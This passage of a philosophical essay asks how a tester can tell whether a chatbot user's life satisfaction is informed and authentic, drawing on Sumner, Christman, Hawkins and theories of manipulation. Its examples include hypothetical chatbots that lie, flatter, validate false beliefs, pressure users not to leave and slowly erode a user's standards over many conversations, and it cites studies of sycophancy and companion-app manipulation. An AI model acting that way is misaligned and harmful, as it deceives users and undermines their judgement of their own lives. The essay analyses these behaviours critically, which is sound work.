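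4. Fix the list before seeing how the person's rating changes, so that nobody can keep adding facts until the rating falls.

The omissions in the second step include facts about alternatives. One of Hawkins's two characters is Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, who spends years with a husband who beats her and tells her she is stupid. She knows she could leave, but she may have little idea how a woman manages on her own, and she badly underestimates her abilities. A list that covered only her present circumstances would leave out the facts she most needs. Hawkins suspects, though, that Celie could learn all this and still not value her options as she should.

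Don Loeb's objection to Brandt's limit, which Gwern quotes, can be raised against any such list. If the relevant facts are those that science accepts today, what is good for a person depends implausibly on the date. This objection has force against a theory of wellbeing but less against a test, because test results are generally relative to what people know at the time, and a tester can repeat the test when better evidence comes in. But the tester should always report which facts were on the list, along with whether B's satisfaction survived them.

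### How the telling changes the answer

Two testers could use the same list and get different ratings. Suppose one tells B bluntly, minutes after the conversation, that the chatbot made everything up. B may then give a much lower rating out of embarrassment at having been fooled, rather than from a considered view of B's life. If the other tester has the same chatbot tell B in the same soothing voice, along with reasons not to mind, the rating may stay high because the chatbot is still influencing B. Ending the list with the good news rather than the bad could also leave B with a different impression.

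Sobel (2009) compares informed judgement to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The experimenters clean the taster's palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody steers the result towards the flavour they hope will win. A disclosure test can use most of these precautions. Someone with no stake in the result should write the facts in neutral words, and someone other than the chatbot should deliver them. Rosati counts freedom from emotional distress among the good conditions for judgement, which is a reason to wait until the first shock has passed. Simple factual questions, which Fumagalli mentions as a method for choice problems, can show whether the person has understood.

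Once B has learned about the lie, B cannot forget it and learn the facts again in a different order, whereas someone tasting ice cream can try vanilla again after chocolate. Experiments can estimate the average effect of order by varying it between groups who rate their lives again after a disclosure, but they cannot show what B would have said under the other order. The same problem arises in training a chatbot on hindsight ratings, because whoever writes the simulated consequences also decides how the rater learns of them.

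There may be no single answer. Fumagalli describes an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel for people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. One option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available. If their choices vary with the presentation, it is indeterminate which option is better for them, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake. Bernheim adds that people often combine the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose.

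The tester can treat ratings the same way. If people in B's position give ratings between 4 and 6 however they are told the truth, a rating of 8 fails the test. If their ratings range from 5 to 8 depending on the wording, the tester should report that range rather than choose a preferred wording.

### The version to adopt

A tester should use the survival version, limit the list of facts, hold the person's standards fixed, and present the facts in more than one way. The other two versions still help the tester decide where to look. A false belief, a baseless belief or a glaring gap in what the person knows is a reason to ask whether the satisfaction would survive, but does not show whether it would.

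The survival version is harder to apply than a check on whether the person's beliefs are true. Checking beliefs requires only the facts, but checking survival also requires the person's reaction to them, and the direct way to get that is to tell the person. Telling B may end the contentment being tested. Predicting B's reaction would avoid this, but the tester would then be guessing at something Sumner leaves to B. Anyone who adopts the survival version also has to accept E's indifference to the fake reconciliation, however strange it looks.

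C may also pass. If C expects little from friends only because the chatbot said that friends generally let people down, the tester can add evidence against that claim to the list, and C's rating may fall. But if C has stopped caring about friendship, C can read the whole list, agree with all of it and still answer 8.

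## Deciding whether the standards are the person's own

Sumner added the autonomy condition for contentment like C's. C would stay content even after learning every fact on the list, because C now wants less from friends. To apply the condition, a tester has to find out whether the standards by which C judges life are C's own.

In a passage that Hawkins quotes, the economist Amartya Sen writes that deprived people with little hope may come to accept their situation, taking pleasure in "small mercies" and suppressing intense suffering to survive, and that it would be a deep ethical mistake to treat their loss as small for that reason. Jon Elster, a political theorist, uses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster distinguishes this from learning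 by the process that changes the desire. A fox who tastes a grape and finds it sour has learned something, whereas Elster's fox unconsciously drops the wish because wanting what he cannot have is unpleasant.

Information is often not enough to make people face suffering they are suppressing, even when they already half know about it. Hawkins explains why, using Sen's example of a dominated housewife. Suppose the men in her community eat first and she is malnourished, exhausted and often lonely. She then learns all about women elsewhere who eat properly and answer to nobody. If she believes that a wife should serve her husband, she may agree that those women are healthier and still not want to live as they do.

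Learning new facts could change her values in two ways. She could learn that a belief on which a value entirely depends is false, such as the belief that women are less intelligent than men, or that two things she values conflict, such as a pleasant life and a wife's proper role. But many values do not depend on a single factual belief, and a woman who discovers the conflict may give up the pleasant life rather than the role. In the passage Petersen quotes, Sumner says that people like her lack autonomy rather than enlightenment.

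Learning where a value came from can sometimes lead a person to reconsider it when other facts do not. Hawkins describes Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, set among Hindu widows in the 1930s, whom custom often forced into poverty and begging. A young man tells Shakuntala, an older widow, that the rules for widows express no religious insight and that people invented them to save families the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, but by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape.

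### Endorsing one's own desires

On some of the most influential accounts of autonomy, whether a value is someone's own does not depend on where it came from. Harry Frankfurt's account relies on people having desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt holds that a desire is truly someone's own if they wholeheartedly identify with it and want it to be the one that moves them to act. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, later stopped requiring that people identify with the desire and required instead that they be able to ask whether they do.

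The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the main objections to these hierarchical accounts. "Identifying" with a desire could mean admitting that one has it, which an addict can do, or approving of it, which few people do with everything in their character. The accounts also face a regress, because if oppression can distort someone's desires, it can also distort their approval of them, which then needs checking by a further judgement, and so on.

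In the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, a woman wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. She seems to have no mixed feelings about any of this, so on Frankfurt's account her deference is autonomous. A hypnotist could implant a desire along with wholehearted approval of it, and that desire would also count as autonomous. C has no mixed feelings about expecting little from friends, so C would pass Frankfurt's test too.

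### Christman's historical test

The philosopher John Christman's solution is to look at how the person came to have the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman published in 1991. They cover desires, but Christman later said that they should also apply to values and character traits. To apply them to C, a tester would do the following:

1. Identify the standard, here C's low expectations of friends, and find out how C came to have it.
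2. Check whether anything stopped C from reflecting at the time. Christman's examples of such obstacles include drugs, intimidation and an education that leaves little room for questions.
3. If nothing did, ask whether C resisted the change, or would have resisted on paying attention to what was happening.
4. If something did, ask whether C would have resisted without that obstacle, while paying attention.
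5. Make sure that the reflection, real or imagined, is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

If C did not resist and would not have resisted given a chance to reflect, the standard is C's own. The hypnotist's victim had no such chance and would presumably have resisted if given one, so the implanted desire fails the test. The test does not rule out any standard because of its content, so people may autonomously expect a great deal from their friends or nothing at all.

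Mele points out that Christman's rationality requirement applies only to a person's reflection on how a desire developed. Someone could reasonably decide at twenty that friends are unreliable and still believe it at forty, despite decades of loyalty from friends. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he also wanted to require the person to be minimally rational in the present.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes two other problems. Whether someone would have resisted can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as how tired the person was at the time. People may also object to how they acquired a trait and still be glad to have it. Christman imagines loving to play the piano while hating his crotchety old teacher's methods.

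Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, therefore asks instead whether the person would feel deeply alienated from the trait if they considered it in the light of its history. If they would, the trait fails the test. In his example, a devoted revolutionary has suppressed the memory of being tortured by kidnappers, and then discovers that she is devoted only because of the torture. If she would disown her commitment on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone who thinks their upbringing was too strict but accepts how they turned out is still autonomous.

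Alienation here is stronger than ordinary regret. An alienated person experiences the trait as a constraint, almost an outside force, and wants to reject it. By 2009 Christman was asking whether the person, after sustained reflection in a variety of conditions, could keep the trait as part of an acceptable story of their life. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) quotes this version, in which an alienated person must both feel and judge that they cannot keep the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Christman's 2009 book as requiring only a negative judgement or a negative emotional reaction. The difference could decide C's case, because C might admit that the new standard is unfair to friends and feel nothing about it.

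Quante objects that Christman wavers between "alienation" and "deep alienation". If any alienation rules out autonomy, hardly anyone is autonomous, since most people have traits they dislike. If only deep alienation does, a person can be quite unhappy with a trait and still count as autonomous. Quante prefers a default-and-challenge approach, which presumes that people are autonomous until someone raises a specific doubt. That would suit a tester, who cannot investigate the history of every standard behind every rating.

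Christman also acknowledges that people know themselves badly. They tend to credit themselves for successes, blame circumstances for failures, and find flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. He replies that the test does not require accurate self-knowledge, drawing on political philosophy, where citizens are entitled to speak for their own values whether or not they understand where those values came from. This reasoning works well for a vote but less well for C's rating, which the tester wants to use as evidence of how C is doing.

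Asking C whether their view of friends is really their own could also unsettle a view that C had held comfortably, and perhaps autonomously. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that they have been thinking over the value of their relationship. Their partner may be badly shaken even if the person has concluded that they are more committed than ever.

### A daughter who trusts her parents

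Hawkins's first objection to the historical test concerns trust. She imagines that the dominated housewife had loving parents who forbade her to speak to a neighbouring minority with different views about women. They sent her to a school that taught subservience every day and severely punished girls who showed independence. The housewife did not resist, because she trusted her parents and teachers and assumed that they were teaching her what was true. Hawkins thinks that, for the same reason, she would not necessarily have resisted even if she had reflected on her education under better conditions.

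Christman seems to expect the girl to resist because, before the indoctrination takes hold, she has no subservient values to stop her from resisting. Hawkins answers that she also has nothing that would lead her to resist. People who find one-sided teaching suspicious already value open inquiry, and this girl has not learned to value it. Full information about how other women live will not necessarily help her later, because she will judge it by values that have passed the test.

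In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman (2020) replies to objections of this kind that typical victims of oppression may not meet the test's conditions for reflection, for example because their school punished independent thought. But in Hawkins's second version of the story, the parents use no harsh methods. They value female subservience, their daughter trusts them, and she comes to value it too. Most children acquire most of their values this way, and the conditions on reflection give Christman no reason to object. Hawkins allows that he might call these values authentic, but she thinks the woman would still be a poor judge of what is good for her.

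Paul Benson raised a similar problem in 1991 with the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends. She spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance because she believes her worth depends on it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so thoroughly that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening.

Bognar describes a general paradox in which the more thoroughly a person is indoctrinated, the more surely they endorse the result. If Shakuntala had been a little more devout, she might have dismissed the young man's remark as blasphemy, and her acceptance of a widow's life would have counted as her own. A test that relies on the person's endorsement is therefore best at detecting indoctrination that has partly failed. Longer reflection does not solve this problem, because the person will reflect using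 the values they were taught.

### People who think they deserve little

Hawkins's second objection is that some people misjudge their lives because they think too little of themselves, even if no one has taught them the wrong values. Celie, the abused wife in *The Color Purple*, probably doesn't believe that women in general should obey men, but years of insults have convinced her that she is worthless. Hawkins suggests that such a person may recognise that another life is happier without seeing it as better for her, because she feels unworthy of it.

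Correcting Celie's beliefs about herself may not change this. Hawkins compares her to highly talented people who spend years in therapy with low self-esteem that no amount of success seems to cure. Ruling out depression is not enough either, because many people with low self-esteem have no psychiatric illness.

One could still try to classify Celie's low opinion of herself as inauthentic, since her husband beat and insulted her into it. Hawkins doubts that this would always work, and introduces a character for whom it is even less plausible. Quoyle, in Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, comes from an unloving family and marries Petal Bear, who steals from him, openly takes lovers and doesn't care about their two daughters. He adores her, and mourns her when she dies while leaving him for another man.

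Hawkins then retells his story without the abuse. This Quoyle is born "rejection-sensitive", meaning criticism and indifference hurt him more than they hurt most people. His parents admire good-looking, assertive men, but he is awkward and shy. To avoid their disapproval he adopts their standard, fails to meet it, and loses more confidence with each failure, until he is again an easy target for someone like Petal Bear. A less sensitive boy in the same family would have been fine. Quoyle's low self-worth comes partly from his own nature, through an ordinary wish to please his parents, so it is hard to call it alien to him, even though it still makes him a bad judge of what he should put up with.

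Hawkins says that Christman's shift to alienation makes no difference to her argument. It might make some difference in Quoyle's case. Low self-worth is painful, so he might want to be rid of it if he saw how it had developed, whereas the trusting daughter would not want to be rid of her beliefs about marriage. But people who feel worthless often think the feeling is accurate, and if Quoyle does too, he would see no reason to disown it.

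### Requiring certain values or conditions

The obvious remedy, which several philosophers have adopted, is to require enough self-worth. Trudy Govier argues that autonomy requires self-trust, because people who do not rely on their own judgement cannot reflect critically. Carolyn McLeod adds that self-trust must be justified, so a person can have too much of it as well as too little. Benson requires people to regard themselves as competent to answer for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts like McLeod's and Benson's "weakly substantive", because they require certain attitudes to oneself without limiting what a person may choose.

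Hawkins objects that somebody has to decide how much self-worth is enough. We usually judge whether people value themselves too little by what they accept, so we need a view about what they should accept before we can set the level. Nearly everyone would agree that the original Quoyle values himself too little, but there would be less agreement about a man who turns down a promotion because he thinks others deserve it more.

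Andrea Westlund tries to avoid judging the content of people's values. She holds that autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate role. Only one is prepared to take up and respond to criticism, and Westlund counts only her as autonomous, even if she never changes her mind. This condition is practical because a tester can challenge C and see what happens. But Benson's student could defend her beauty routine fluently, and a chatbot that had talked C out of expecting much from friends would also have given C plenty of arguments to repeat.

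Strongly substantive accounts go further and rule out some values. Hill thinks the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she fails to treat herself as a moral equal. Marina Oshana looks at people's circumstances. On her view, someone whose daily life another person controls has limited autonomy, however content they are and however carefully they chose the arrangement.

| Account | When a standard is the person's own | Trusting daughter, raised without harsh methods |
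|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The person wholeheartedly identifies with it | Passes |
| Christman, 1991 | They would not have resisted acquiring it | Passes |
| Christman, revised | They would not feel alienated from it, knowing its history | Probably passes |
| Benson, McLeod | They also have enough self-worth or justified self-trust | Depends on how she sees herself |
| Westlund | They are prepared to answer criticism of it | Depends on how she takes criticism |
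| Hill | It is compatible with regarding oneself as an equal | Fails |
| Oshana | They have practical control over their own life | Fails |

Hill and Oshana reach the verdict that Hawkins's example seems to call for, but they do it by deciding in advance that some ways of life cannot be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and wear the veil in public. They say openly that this limits their education and mobility, but they also value the modesty and social standing it brings. Uma Narayan, who reports on them, objects to treating such women as dupes. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) makes a related argument that accounts which build social conditions into autonomy lead to perverse conclusions. Respect for autonomy is one of the main protections people have against others who would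 run their lives for their own good, and oppressed people lose that protection under an account on which they lack autonomy.

Some of these accounts are too strict, because a rule against expecting little from friends would discount the satisfaction of hermits and some very contented introverts along with C's. Others require freedom from other people's control, which is not relevant here because nobody controls C's daily life.

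### Judging the process from outside

A tester who does not want to ban particular values, and cannot rely on the person's endorsement, can ask an outsider to judge how the person came to hold their values. In the first version of the daughter's story, an outsider would object that she heard only one side, could not speak to people who disagreed, and attended a school that punished girls who doubted. *Water* adds the question of who gains. An outsider can ask all of this without deciding whether subservience is bad.

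This gives up part of the subject's sovereignty, because someone else now decides how much an influence matters. The outsider's criteria are also not neutral, because they come from the commitment to open inquiry that the daughter lacks. They are still less intrusive than Hill's, because a woman can meet them even if she chooses a life that the outsider would hate.

If an influence changed only part of someone's outlook, the person can still judge the influence, as the revolutionary can judge her kidnappers. The problem Bognar identifies arises when the influence has also changed the standards the person would use to judge it. A tester has good reason to overrule the person only in that situation, and only if the process itself was objectionable.

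The second version of the daughter's story involves no objectionable process, so her contentment passes. So does any contentment that the retold Quoyle manages. This is a serious failure for a theory of wellbeing, since both seem to be doing worse than they think. But a test for manipulated contentment only has to detect manipulation, and nobody manipulated either of them. Passing them is therefore correct, though it doesn't prove that they are doing well. Quoyle's case would be different if a chatbot noticed how little he thought he deserved and encouraged him to be grateful for Petal Bear.

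Hawkins would give the person less authority than this. She thinks that a life is good only if the person living it can appreciate it from the inside, but that someone can have a bad life without being able to see that it is bad. The housewife would value a healthier life if she were living it and had values to match. This argument is persuasive in the housewife's case because her present values prevent her from seeing how bad acute suffering is. It helps less with C, who is not obviously suffering. C would probably appreciate a life with close friends if C had the values to match, but a sociable person given C's new values might appreciate C's quiet life just as much.

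### Three hundred friendly conversations

Now suppose C's standards change over a year and three hundred conversations instead of in one sitting. In January C thinks a good friend who behaves badly deserves a second chance. The chatbot is warm and attentive, and C comes to trust it. It agrees that the friend was thoughtless. In March it remarks that C need not always be the one to call. By the summer it is telling C that depending on few people is wise. In December C thinks it is naive to expect friends to make up after a quarrel, and rates life at 8. None of the conversations contained a lie or any obvious pressure.

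C resembles Hawkins's trusting daughter in some ways, but C was an adult with settled views when the conversations began. Copp argues in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that socialization creates an agent capable of autonomy, and that children do not choose their values autonomously. The daughter may have had very few values before her parents began to shape them. In January, C already had views about friendship, and probably also about what counts as a fair argument.

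Being an adult did not protect C, and another of Benson's examples suggests why. An excitable, passionate woman trusts her husband, a physician, who treats her temperament as a sign of instability. She gradually loses confidence in herself. Her reasoning is intact, but she does not resist, because his reasons have the backing of a scientific establishment she also trusts. C's trust in the chatbot could prevent resistance in the same way, though it would rest on the chatbot's friendliness rather than on medical authority.

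Christman's 1991 test gives different results depending on how much of the history C considers at once. C would not have resisted any single conversation, and perhaps had no reason to. But if someone had told C in January that a year of these talks would leave C with no wish to repair a friendship, C might well have stopped. The tester should therefore ask about the whole series, because the whole series formed the standard.

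The revised test has the same problem in another form. Christman wants the history "adequately described", but this history has at least two accurate descriptions. One is that the chatbot helped C stop chasing people who let C down. Another is that it took C's side in every quarrel and never asked what the friend might say. C may feel alienated after hearing one description but not the other. Even after hearing both, C will judge them by December's standards, which the chatbot helped form. If C asks the chatbot how to interpret the history, Bognar's paradox becomes worse.

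Counting trust as an obstacle to reflection would not help either. People learn most of what they know from those they trust, and hundreds of dinners with a wise friend could also lower someone's expectations. Hawkins notes that Sumner does not treat values as alien just because we acquired them from other people. The same change could be a loss of standards for one person and a sensible recovery from years of one-sided friendships for another.

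A better approach is to ask C's January self to judge the process, while leaving open whether the result is an improvement. Requiring January's C to approve December's standards would rule out most personal growth, since people often come to value things they once thought foolish. But January's C could say whether this was an acceptable way to change someone's mind. C might accept a year of discussion with someone who argued both sides, but reject a year with a chatbot that took C's side because its developers had trained it on ratings and people like replies that take their side. That explanation of the chatbot's behavior is the closest equivalent to what the young man told Shakuntala, and it could be true even if nobody intended C to lose a friend.

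The tester would have to ask these questions in January, or guess the answers later and accept Christman's warning about hypothetical tests. January's C might also be too trusting to object to anything. An outsider then has to look at the conversations with the questions that applied to the daughter's school:

- Did C hear the other side of the quarrels?
- Did the chatbot encourage C to talk to people who might disagree, or make this seem pointless?
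- What happened when C defended the friend?
- Would the chatbot have moved C in the same direction if the friend had been loyal?

Suppose the answers are bad. The chatbot always agreed with C, changed the subject when C defended the friend, and would have done the same whatever the friend was like. The tester explains this to C, who shrugs and says it was good advice anyway. When E shrugged at the fake reconciliation, the tester had to accept that response, provided nobody had taught E not to care. But C's shrug comes from the standards in dispute, so the tester can reasonably discount the 8. She should say that this is her judgement of the process and that C disagrees.

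## Applying the conditions to what chatbots do

The tester discounts C's rating because of how the chatbot changed C's mind. Manipulation concerns the influence behind a person's evaluation of their life, whereas authenticity concerns the evaluation itself. Contentment can therefore be inauthentic even if nobody manipulated the person, and authentic even if somebody did.

Suppose the friend's sister writes to B that the friend has forgiven B. B shows the message to the chatbot, which reasonably replies that this sounds like good news, and B's rating rises to 8. But the sister has misunderstood, and the friend is still just as angry. B's satisfaction is as uninformed as it was when the chatbot lied, but nobody has manipulated B.

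The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a contrasting example. Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Suppose he exaggerates how much her friends would despise her for going back. Two years later, she knows what Irving did and is satisfied with her life by the same standards that made her leave. Her satisfaction is authentic even though Irving manipulated her. The encyclopedia suggests that manipulating her may have been right on balance, though it would have been better to find another way to help.

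Anyone who uses a rating as evidence of wellbeing needs to know whether the evaluation is authentic. A developer deciding how a chatbot should behave also has to ask whether it manipulates people. A chatbot that frightened A into apologising would have done something objectionable even though the friendship it saved is real.

### What theories of manipulation add

Philosophers have mostly explained manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential version of the bypassing view, on which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. AI researchers often describe manipulation similarly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often working covertly, by obscuring the influencer's intentions or using emotional and cognitive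 weaknesses to escape scrutiny.

The view that manipulation has to be hidden draws attention to influences that Sumner's conditions can miss. A chatbot's warm tone or encouraging endings could raise a user's life satisfaction rating without giving them a false belief or changing their standards. But hiddenness is a poor guide to what is wrong with an influence. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know what the smell is for and still be swayed by it. Many hidden influences are also innocent, since much ordinary judgement relies on processes that people never notice. Klenk's moral worry is that if manipulation has to be hidden, then exposing it ends it, so the job of preventing it falls to the victims, who must learn to spot it.

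*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery view the most influential account. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something that matters less to the choice. The part about beliefs overlaps with the information condition, but the part about attention is more useful to a tester, because a person can know every relevant fact and still give a high rating while focusing on things that matter less.

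The view that manipulation is trickery does not seem to explain charm or nagging. Trickery also usually requires an intention to trick, which is hard to attribute to software. Klenk describes tools that show visitors different versions of a web page and automatically keep whichever sells more. The winning version may be full of manipulative design although nobody set out to trick anyone. Training a chatbot on ratings can have the same result, since it favours whatever the raters liked.

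Klenk therefore proposes an indifference criterion, on which an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain its form. The aim can be a system's function as well as somebody's intention. C's chatbot agreed with C because people like agreement, whatever the friend had done, so it manipulated C even if nobody meant it to.

Read strictly, the criterion classes too much as manipulation. A preference model rewards both honest advice and flattery because raters picked them, so even the good advice A received would be manipulative. It seems fairer to ask whether the chatbot's replies depend on the relevant reasons. A good chatbot would not have suggested an apology if A had done nothing wrong, whereas C's chatbot would have taken C's side whatever C had done.

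The pressure view covers influence that makes refusal harder without forcing anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, can apply similar pressure when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studied this by having a language model pose as a user, exchange a few messages with each app and say goodbye. It sorted the manipulative replies into six kinds, one of which was pressing the user with questions.

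Pressure can change how a user rates their life satisfaction without changing their beliefs or standards. If a user types 8 because they think a 5 would hurt the companion chatbot, the answer is insincere.

One could call an influence manipulative if it fits any of these views. Klenk objects that this makes it unclear which remedy is needed, because a disclaimer might help against hidden influence but do nothing about pressure. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests naming the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. This suits a tester better than waiting for philosophers to agree on a definition.

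### Eight things a chatbot might do

Suppose that in each of these cases the user's rating rises from 5 to 8.

| What the chatbot does | Information condition | Autonomy condition | Fact on which the verdict turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate reassurance | Passes | Passes | Whether the evidence supports it |
| Reframes a bleak thought, as in cognitive therapy | Passes if the new reading fits the facts | Passes if the user still judges by their own standards | Whether the user checked the old thought or just replaced it |
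| Gives comfort the user asked for | Passes | Passes | Whether the user knew what sort of fact was missing |
| Flatters the user | Often fails | Usually passes | Whether the satisfaction depends on having earned the praise |
| Validates a false belief | Usually fails | Passes at first | Whether the user would still answer 8 without the belief |
| Professes affection, as a companion | Depends on the user | Passes unless the user has learned to want less from people | What the user takes the affection to be |
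| Distracts the user from a problem | Depends on the problem | Passes | Whether the rating holds when the user thinks about the problem again |
| Advises the user to expect less | Passes if the user knows the alternatives | Depends on the process | Whether the loss can be changed, and whether the chatbot tried to find out |

D received accurate reassurance. Reframing is less straightforward, because it changes how people interpret facts they already have. In cognitive therapy, a therapist helps the client treat a thought such as "everyone at work despises me" as a claim to check against the evidence. A chatbot can do this too, or it can supply a more cheerful thought without any checking. Either way, the user may come to think "they were probably just busy", but only the user who has checked has a reason to believe it. That user has also learned a method they can use to check the chatbot's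 own suggestions.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a trained therapist does not accept a client's every narrative. They define sycophancy in chatbots as unjustified agreement or endorsement, and they want developers to keep emotional support separate from endorsement of the user's beliefs. They cite reports of chatbots reinforcing users' delusions. Some of these users said they were frightened or unsure, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who later read the conversations said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of their evidence.

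A tester reading such a transcript might see only kindness. "That must be terrifying" does not endorse the idea that the neighbours are spies, but a frightened person may hear it that way. The tester therefore has to ask what the user took it to mean. Long-running validation can also affect autonomy by teaching the user to treat everyone who disagrees as an enemy. A list of facts will not help much then, and the tester has to examine the process, as she did with C.

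Comfort the user asked for is different because the user has a say in what the chatbot leaves out. The constitution Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its Claude models allows Claude to hold back the odds from someone like the patient who declined her survival statistics. It also allows Claude to play a role the user requests, even if this involves saying false things, because both sides know that Claude isn't speaking for itself. A widow who asks a chatbot to talk like her husband for an evening therefore has no false belief to correct, unless she begins to forget that she asked for the role-play.

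The constitution's most difficult example is a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not simply answer that nothing could have been done. It can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. This humane answer may console the owner without misleading them if they take it as intended, but they could also come away believing that the illness was untreatable. The tester can find out by asking what the owner now believes about the illness, and the consolation fails if it depends on that mistake.

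As with F's novel, flattery fails the information condition only if the user cares about having earned it. Whether a companion's affection fails also depends on what the user values. Griffin, in the passage that Sumner quotes, would rather have people's authentic reactions than sweet imitations of love from consummate actors. Someone who shares this preference and believes that the companion singled them out would probably withdraw their rating on learning that it talks this way to everyone, but a user who enjoys the companion as interactive fiction would have no reason to. The tester can describe how the companion works and let the user react. She should not try to settle whether it feels anything, because the evidence is disputed.

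A chatbot's affection can meet the information condition and still change what a user wants from other people. Denton and colleagues cite research in which companions improved wellbeing among people who already had moderate social networks. They also warn that a companion that is rarely angry or disappointed may leave users less able to tolerate people who are. If a user rates life at 8 because ordinary friends now seem like too much trouble, the tester should examine the autonomy condition.

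A distracted user may know everything and have unchanged standards. Suppose a man has an unopened letter from the bank on his kitchen table, spends the evening chatting with a chatbot about football, and then rates his life 8. The tester can mention the letter and ask again. If he drops to 4, the 8 was not a considered answer. If the bank is closed until Monday and he has already arranged to call, he may reasonably stay at 8, and the conversation was a good use of his evening.

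### The disclosure test

A tester can also tell the user how and why the chatbot produced their contentment, then see whether the contentment lasts. This is the survival version of the information condition, limited to facts about the chatbot. It bears on both conditions, because when C learns why the chatbot always took C's side, C also learns something about where C's new standards came from. Anthropic uses a similar idea when it defines deception as creating false beliefs that people "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening".

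The disclosure has to contain something the person does not already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was doing so. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The label gave almost no one new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Support rose by only 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its aim.

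More specific labels can fail too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants in which chatbots steered people towards sponsored products. An explicit warning and a "Sponsored" label did not make the persuasion visible enough to them. They seem to have learned more from a full debriefing, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation. Both papers are about opinions or purchases, not life satisfaction, but they suggest that a tester should describe what the chatbot did in this conversation and for what purpose.

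Some techniques still work after a full explanation, which sometimes counts in their favour. Cognitive therapists can explain their method at the outset, and writing down evidence against a bleak thought helps a client no less when she knows why she is doing it. But the smell of cookies also still works after it is explained, and flattery may too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels of increasing severity on people seeking advice about personal conflicts. The most severe warned that the chatbot was sycophantic and that this could affect their relationships and wellbeing. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence. The paper suggests that flattery may be harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns the user's view of themselves rather than something external. *AI Watchdog* (2026)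 cites similar findings about manipulative interface designs, which people say still influence them after they have recognised the trick.

A rating that stays at 8 after disclosure is therefore ambiguous. The user may have considered the explanation and decided that it doesn't matter, or the explanation may have failed to change a feeling. The tester can learn more by asking for reasons. F might say, "I know it praises everyone, but I finished a book this year and I'm proud of it," in which case the rating no longer depends on the praise. It still does if F says, "I know, but it really seemed to mean it." The tester can also ask whether F would want the chatbot to respond to the next draft in the same way. Someone who says no has rejected the method, even if they are still satisfied.

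Other effects fade once explained even though they did no harm. A friend who comes with you to hospital may ask about your garden to take your mind off the scan, and the distraction will stop working if the friend announces the purpose of each question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts much everyday tact as manipulation, including the use of non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that they can get along with others. He concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. The hospital visit is harmless whether or not one accepts his broad use of the word. The explanation ends a pleasant mood, but the test should count only a change in how the person judges their life.

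Disclosure can also make people doubt a sound judgement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to argue from facts and evidence, yet disclosure still halved its influence. Participants may have been right to suspect that the evidence was one-sided, or they may have discounted good arguments because they now distrusted the source. The disclosure covered the chatbot's aim, its method and the concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of these reduced its influence.

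If D learned that developers had trained the chatbot to please people, D too might doubt that the friend's message was as warm as it had seemed. The tester should then let D reread the message. If the chatbot gave someone good reasons, they can go back to those reasons and regain their confidence without trusting the chatbot, but B would find no such reasons. The disclosure test is most useful for finding suspicious cases, which the tester can then settle with facts about the person's life.

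### Acceptance and resignation

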